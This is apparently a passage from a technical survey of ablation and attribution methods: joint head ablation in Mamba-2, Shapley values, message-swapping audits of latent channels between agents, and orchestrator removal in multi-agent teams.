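Even when removing one set of components does a lot of specific damage, removing another set may do as much. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) found this in Mamba-2, a language model that reads text in order and keeps a running summary called the state. A gate in each head controls how strongly each token changes the state, and many gates respond strongly to boundary tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text.

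Jiang and Zhang selected heads in two ways. Set A contained heads whose gates responded to the start marker but not to newlines or the other token types they tested. Set B contained the heads with the highest activations. In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, the sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. The table shows how much more the loss rose when they silenced each set than when they silenced an equal number of random heads. Loss is in nats, and a rise of 0.69 halves the probability of the right token.

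| Model size and tokens scored | Set A | Set B | A without the shared heads | B without the shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7 billion, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |
| 1.3 billion, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3 billion, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |

In the larger model, the two sets have effects of similar size, so a researcher who had tested only one of them could have called it *the* location of the behaviour, with a good control to support the claim. In the smaller model, B's effect is about four times A's at the start of a text and nearly five times A's for newlines.

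The last two columns show whether the shared heads explain the result. In every row, removing at least one of the sets without its shared heads still does more harm than removing random heads, and Jiang and Zhang conclude that the location is not unique. But this holds for both sets only for newlines in the larger model. In the smaller model, removing A without its shared heads does less harm than removing random heads, so there is little sign that A performs the task independently of B. The results show that A is not the only location, but they don't show that each model has two complete circuits.

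The two sets are also unlikely to be substitutes for each other. If either were enough on its own, silencing the other would have little effect. The model seems to need heads from both sets, or else silencing either set disrupts something they share. Jiang and Zhang did not test which explanation is right.

They recommend also selecting components by a second criterion, then ablating each selection without the components the two share. This takes only two more ablations. They also found that changing the gate signal in set A's heads altered the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the heads' outputs raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads therefore matter for some reason other than the gate signal used to find them.

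### The Shapley value

When the effect of removing a component depends on what else is missing, one option is to average over all the possibilities. The Shapley value, from game theory, does this. Remove all the components, restore them one at a time in some order, and record how much performance rises when each returns. A component's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

φ_i = average of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

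Here v is performance above guessing, and S is the set of components restored before i. The values add up to the performance of the whole network. *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* introduced the method for lesion data, under the name multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis.

Suppose two components, P and Q, are redundant, and either is enough for 6 points. Removing just one doesn't lower the score, so single ablation gives each a 0. If both are removed and then restored one at a time, whichever is restored first adds 6 points and the other adds none. Averaging over the two orders gives each component 3 points, which describes their contributions much better than 0 does.

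Now suppose P supplies 2 points and Q supplies 4, and both depend on the channel inside block K, which adds 1 point of its own. Restoring K adds 7 points when K is restored last (two of the six orders) and 1 point when it is restored first (two orders). It adds 3 points if only P is already back, and 5 if only Q is. K's average contribution is (7 + 7 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 5)/6 = 4 points.

| Component | Own contribution | Score from single ablation | Shapley value |
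|---|---|---|---|
| K, with the channel | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| P | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The Shapley values no longer count any points twice, but K still gets the most credit. K and each sender split the sender's points equally because neither contributes anything without the other. P and Q now get too little, although single ablation had scored them correctly. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* illustrates the method with an orchestra, in which a conductor has a large value because the others play badly without one. The value is a reasonable measure of what the performance depends on, but it is little help in finding where the sound comes from.

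The average also hides how components work together. The table compares three pairs that each produce 6 points.

| How P and Q work | P alone | Q alone | Both | Loss from removing P | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Each adds its own part | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

All three pairs have the same Shapley values, but a developer who wanted to remove the behaviour would have to treat them differently. In the first pair, disabling only one component has no effect on the behaviour.

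### Multi-site lesions in practice

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) tested single and joint lesions on a network that played a classic arcade game and was small enough to lesion exhaustively. They measured the contributions of all its nodes and the links between them. They report that lesioning one element at a time gave biased results and missed important details that lesioning several together revealed. Their motivation came from neuroscience, where researchers can rarely try more than a few combinations.

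In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) extended the method to much larger networks, including the language model Mixtral-8x7B. They calculate a separate Shapley value for each part of the output, such as each pixel of a generated image, whereas earlier versions gave one value per component. They report that some of Mixtral's experts, which are alternative blocks within the network, are specific to particular languages. As the example of K shows, this means that output in a language depends on an expert across many combinations of lesions, but it doesn't establish what the expert computes.

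The main practical obstacle is the number of combinations. Three components give 8 possible networks, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small give about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers therefore have to estimate the values from a random sample of removal orders. Even 1,000 orders would mean testing up to 144,000 damaged versions of GPT-2 small, each on many prompts. Conditional Co-Ablation needed only 283 versions because it considers just one joint removal, but the researcher has to know roughly what to remove first. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered the method's success from about 94% to 74%.

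A more basic objection is that the average doesn't describe any network people use. In a random order, a component is equally likely to be restored first, last or anywhere in between, so about half of its Shapley value comes from networks that lack more than half of the other components. Such networks may not produce sensible text, and their later layers receive values that did not occur in training. In MambaVision, removing components as a group caused a loss several times the sum of the losses from removing them singly, which suggests that the effect on the result could be large.

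Defenders of the method can reply that nobody uses a network with one component missing either, and that single ablation gives the wrong answer whenever components are redundant. This justifies joint removal, but not giving a nearly empty network as much weight as a nearly complete one. When only a few components are in dispute, a researcher can report the performance of every combination instead of an average. For K, P and Q that means eight networks. The one with only K intact scores 1 point above guessing, which is K's own contribution and appears in neither its ablation score nor its Shapley value. In a real network, this works only if the researcher has found all the components that send signals through K.

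## Removing channels and agents in multi-agent systems

When several language-model agents work together, each agent is a component and the shared channel is whatever passes between them, usually text. Some newer systems instead pass on the sender's internal state, most often its key-value cache, which holds the vectors that attention layers store for each token so that later tokens can use them. In LatentMAS, one of these systems, the agents are copies of the same model, and the receiver prepends the sender's cache to its own. Its developers report better results than with text and attribute them to the "latent thoughts" in the cache.

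### Closing a channel and swapping its messages

Closing the channel can't test this explanation. Without the cache, the receiver loses whatever the sender worked out about the question. It also loses some starting context, which may affect its reasoning regardless of what that context contains. A fall in accuracy could come from either loss.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, separate the two by changing the message just before it reaches the receiver, while keeping the receiver's model, prompt and own context the same. They compare four settings:

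- No message.
- A matching message, which the sender produced from the question the receiver has to answer.
- A mismatched message of about the same length, which the same sender produced from another question in the same test.
- A self-generated message, which the receiver produces with a matched amount of computation.

The effect of the channel on accuracy then splits exactly in two:

matching − none = (mismatched − none) + (matching − mismatched)

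The first bracket is the effect of receiving a message about a different question, and the second is the effect of the content matching the question. Zhang and Emu applied this decomposition to LatentMAS with two sizes of the open model Qwen3, on school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and science questions (ARC-Challenge). The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Test and model | Matching − none | Mismatched − none | Matching − mismatched |
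|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

On the competition problems, the channel raised the 8B model's accuracy by 10 points, but about 8 of those points remained when the message was about a different problem. Someone who had only closed the channel could have credited all 10 points to the sender's information about the problem.

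On GSM8K, swapping in messages about other problems lowers the 4B model's score by 5.17 points, although closing the channel would suggest that the messages hardly matter. The model did slightly worse with matching messages than with none, so the drop doesn't show that matching messages helped. A mismatched message can mislead the receiver, and the drop includes any harm this causes. In Li and Janson's terms, the swap deletes information and may also spoof.

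The self-generated message tests whether the benefit requires a second agent. For the 8B model on MATH-500, the sender's matching messages beat the self-generated ones by 10 points (95% interval 2.5 to 20). Zhang and Emu conclude that a separate agent can help even when the content effect is small. But the sender's mismatched messages also beat the self-generated ones, by about 8 points, so most of this advantage can't come from what the sender worked out about the problem.

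The samples are small. The 8B result on MATH-500 comes from one run of 40 problems, so a 10-point difference is four problems. The audit also cannot show that the content effect on GSM8K and MATH-500 is negligible, because none of the intervals for it fell within the ±1 point limit that Zhang and Emu had set.

### The restoration score and the validity checks

To find which part of a message matters, Zhang and Emu start from a mismatched message and restore selected parts of the matching one, such as certain layers of the cache. They define the restoration score of a set of parts C as

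NLD(C) = (LD with C restored − LD mismatched) / (LD matching − LD mismatched)

LD is a difference in log-probability that measures how strongly the receiver favours the answer. The formula is the normalized score from activation patching, applied between two agents instead of inside one model. The score is meaningful only if the two messages give clearly different values of LD, because otherwise the divisor is close to zero.

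Three checks test whether the code does what it should:

1. If the researcher hides the message from the receiver, it should make no difference which message it was. Any remaining effect means that information reaches the receiver by another route.
2. If the "replacement" is the matching message itself, the effect should be zero. Otherwise the act of replacing a message changes something.
3. Restoring every part should give a score of exactly 1. A lower score suggests that the list of parts is incomplete.

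Zhang and Emu don't report the results of these checks or any restoration scores. They do report that repeating a run with identical settings gave exactly the same output, so random variation between replays can't explain the differences.

### A larger audit of three systems

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) reports a similar audit with 500 questions per setting and up to five runs. The audit also tested replacing the cache with zeros, and the results show how misleading a simple ablation can be. On medical exam questions, zeroing LatentMAS's cache lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 14.7 points, but a mismatched cache lowered it by only 0.4 (90% interval −1.3 to 2.1).

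The LatentMAS paper had claimed an average gain of 2.8% over text. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested whether the content effect was within ±2.8 points, and it was in all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and test. The largest effect was 1.52 points, for the 4B model on GSM8K, where Zhang and Emu had found 5.17. Cheng and colleagues' smaller figure is more credible because their sample was larger, though the two audits used different questions and settings.

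A small content effect could mean that the channel carries no usable content, or that the receiver can answer without it. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a task that the receiver can't do alone. The sender sees four invented pairs of words, and the receiver has to pick a given word's partner from four options. They ran this test on LatentMAS, KVComm and C2C. KVComm passes on only some layers of the cache, 11 of 36 in this test, and C2C uses a trained network to translate one model's cache for a different model.

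| System (receiver: Qwen3-8B) | Matching message | Mismatched message | Zeroed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 2% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 24% |
| C2C | 23% | 23% | 6% |

LatentMAS clearly transmits the pairs, KVComm transmits a little, and C2C shows no sign of transmitting them. Yet zeroing C2C's message lowers accuracy by 17 points. A researcher who saw only that drop would conclude that C2C passes on useful information, but the receiver was only guessing even with the message intact, and zeroing made it do worse than guessing. Cheng and colleagues tested C2C in one released configuration, and they don't claim that the gains its developers report on other tasks are false.

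The LatentMAS result also shows why a mismatched message can exaggerate the content effect. Sending the message from another example lowered accuracy to 11%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because about 64% of the receiver's answers fitted that example's pairs. As a more neutral comparison, Cheng and colleagues sent pairs in the same format that were unrelated to the question, and the receiver scored about 24%. Of the 98 points that LatentMAS lost to zeroing, about 76 therefore depended on the relevant pairs and 22 on receiving a well-formed message at all.

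### Removing an orchestrator

When a team of agents fails, its developer also wants to know which agent to change. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that a small error can spread from agent to agent until its source is hard to find. One way to look for the source is to remove each agent in turn.

Suppose an agent called the orchestrator assigns a team's work, relays every message between the other agents, and returns the final answer. The table compares two such teams (the numbers are invented).

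| Version of the team | Tasks solved when the orchestrator only passes messages on | Tasks solved when the orchestrator also plans well |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 60% | 60% |
| Without the orchestrator | 0% | 0% |
| With a simple program that forwards messages and returns the last answer | 58% | 20% |

Removing the orchestrator stops both teams, so this ablation attributes 60 points to it in each. Replacing it with the forwarding program keeps the channel open and shows that the orchestrator's own decisions contribute 2 points in one team and 40 in the other. Removing the orchestrator ablates the whole channel, just as deleting block K also deletes the channel inside it.

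Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compared removal with other interventions in real teams. Each team had four or five workers running GPT-5.4, and some also had an orchestrator. The tasks were planning in a Minecraft-like game, office work, document research and programming. The workers operated independently, communicated with one another, communicated only through the orchestrator (a centralized team), or did both (a hybrid team). Lu and colleagues intervened on an agent in four ways:

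- Remove it and run the team without it.
- Ask a language model to judge whether the team would have succeeded without it.
- Run it on another model, GPT-OSS-120B, with the same role, instructions and tools.
- Give it improved instructions.

Shapley values were calculated by testing every combination of agents. In every centralized and hybrid team, removing the orchestrator lowered the success rate more than removing any other agent, by 0.16 to 0.34 on this measure. Swapping the orchestrator's model changed the success rate by only −0.04 to +0.03.

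Removal identifies the agents that the team can't run without, which Lu and colleagues call structural bottlenecks. Changing the orchestrator's model had little effect, so orchestrating these teams doesn't require GPT-5.4 in particular. The orchestrator's decisions may still matter, because the substitute can plan too. Testing a program that only forwards messages would help to settle this, but Lu and colleagues did not do so. A substitute also has to be capable enough to keep the channel open. When Lu and colleagues used a very small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the replaced agents did almost nothing useful, and the result resembled removal.

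The choice of intervention also changes how concentrated the credit looks. If p_i is agent i's share of the total, ignoring signs, and n is the number of agents, Lu and colleagues measure this by

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_n log p_n) / log n

H is 1 when all agents have equal shares and 0 when one agent has everything. In the centralized team that played the game, H was 0.58 for removing agents and 0.93 for changing their models. A developer who saw only the removal scores would think the team depended on its agents much more unequally than a developer who saw only the scores from changing models.

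The programming team's Coder is a different kind of bottleneck. Only it can edit the solution, so no team without it can solve anything. Removing it lowers success by more than 0.6 in the teams without an orchestrator. But changing its model also lowers success in every version of the team, so its ability matters as well as its exclusive edit access.

Lu and colleagues add that some researchers give a team a score of zero if it can't run. This mixes an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running.

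### What removal scores are good for

Removal is a sensible test when the decision is whether to remove an agent. Lu and colleagues used 100 tasks to rank the agents and tested the rankings on 200 others. In the office teams, removing the agent that looked most expendable raised success by 3.5 points, and the teams processed 26.5% less text.

The same scores are a poorer guide to other changes. When Lu and colleagues used removal scores to choose which agent's instructions to improve, the teams averaged 44.2% success, compared with 48.0% when they chose by testing improved instructions on each agent separately. The Coder had a high removal score but gained only 0.02 to 0.03 from better instructions.

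The outcome that researchers measure matters too. In a team of agents that gives medical advice, changing the models of three agents raised the team's score on ethics questions by 4 points without lowering diagnostic accuracy. Removing the three agents ranked highest for removal lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

Asking a language model judge to predict the result of a removal takes much less compute than running the team again, but it is unreliable. In the game, the judge was wrong in 30 to 52% of individual cases, mostly because it predicted success where the reduced team failed. Stronger judges were not consistently more accurate.

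Removing one agent at a time gave a ranking similar to the Shapley ranking (average correlation 0.82) with much less computation, partly because both methods put the same indispensable agent at the same end of the ranking. When that agent was always present and only the others were ranked, the correlation was 0.113 lower on average. The two methods agreed much less in the office team, where two agents had identical roles and removing just one made almost no difference. Correlations there were as low as 0.10 in teams without an orchestrator.

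### Dividing the effect of one action

A removal changes everything an agent does. To study a single action, a researcher can ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at one point. But the effect of that change includes the later decisions of all the other agents. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides this effect between the agents' later responses and changes in the environment.

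Let a be the action the agent took and r the later actions of all agents. Let a′ be the alternative action and r′ the later actions that would have followed it. If Y is the outcome, then

total effect = Y(a′, r′) − Y(a, r)

through the agents = Y(a, r′) − Y(a, r)

through the environment = Y(a′, r′) − Y(a, r′)

The last two add up to the first. The middle quantity, Y(a, r′), combines the original action with the responses to the alternative one. This combination can't happen in reality, but a researcher can calculate it in a simulation.

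In one of their simulations, a language model called the planner instructs two actors to collect coloured objects and deliver them. Some coloured squares carry a penalty, which is smaller for an actor with an object of the same colour. One actor should fetch a pink object, but the researchers make it take a green one, and the planner then sends it to a different destination. Suppose the team scores 10 points with the pink object and 4 with the green one (these scores are invented). If the actor had taken the new route but incurred the penalties for carrying the pink object, the team would have scored 8. The total effect is −6, with 8 − 10 = −2 through the agents' responses and 4 − 8 = −4 through the environment.

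As with interacting components in a network, the order of the changes matters. Each part could be a different size if we changed the environment before the responses.

Triantafyllou and colleagues then use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part among individual agents. The actor gets all of it and the planner gets none, because the planner can't affect the environment directly. But the actor took the new route because the planner changed its instructions. By contrast, removing an orchestrator can give too much credit to an agent that only passes instructions on.

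In another simulation, a clinician and an AI system treat a patient with sepsis. In one case where treatment failed, overriding the AI's advice at one point would have made success 82% likely. About 46% of this effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54% from the direct influence on the patient's condition. These figures rely on assumptions about how chance affects events, because nobody can observe the same case both with and without the override.

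### Where the comparison with networks fails

An agent can notice when an expected report doesn't arrive, and it may ask again, do the work itself or give up. A later layer in a network also responds to an ablation, but only within a single run, and it can't request the missing signal. Removing an agent from a team therefore measures the combined effect of losing its work and of any new plan the others make, which can make the loss smaller or larger.

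Swapping messages doesn't fully avoid this problem when the messages are text. An agent working on a travel booking would probably recognize a report about a chemistry problem as a mistake and ignore it. A better replacement is another message that the sender could have written at that point in the conversation. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method, C3, that keeps the conversation up to that point fixed, samples alternative messages from one agent and compares the results.

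Repeated runs of a team also differ without any intervention, because agents usually choose their words partly at random. Even with the randomness set to zero, models on shared servers can vary because the order of the arithmetic depends on how many requests the server handles together. Lu and colleagues set the randomness to zero, but the results for the different combinations of agents still had a correlation of only 0.76 to 0.86 between repeats of their removal experiments.

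*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) shows how this variation can lead us to blame the wrong step. Suppose a customer-service agent looks up an order, decides whether to give a refund, and then writes to the customer. It makes the wrong decision half the time, whatever the lookup returns, and it made the wrong one in the run we are studying. We rerun the conversation many times from each step.

| Rerun from | Wrong refunds |
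|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 50% |
| Deciding on the refund | 50% |
| Writing to the customer | 100% |

Rerunning from the lookup also repeats the decision, which is the only reason the lookup seems to matter as much as the decision. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step from which a rerun still changes the outcome, which here is the decision. In a test on an artificial three-step process, the rule found the right step. The rule is less suitable when several steps cause a failure together, and Shah uses the Shapley value for those cases.

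The same problem affects the removal of an agent that speaks early in a conversation, because every later message is generated again. A fair comparison would also rerun the intact team from the same point, the same number of times, and attribute only the difference in results to the removal. On a local model that handles one request at a time, a researcher can replay a run exactly by fixing the random numbers. But once a removal changes one message, the conversation after it can change too, and the same random numbers no longer correspond to the same choices.
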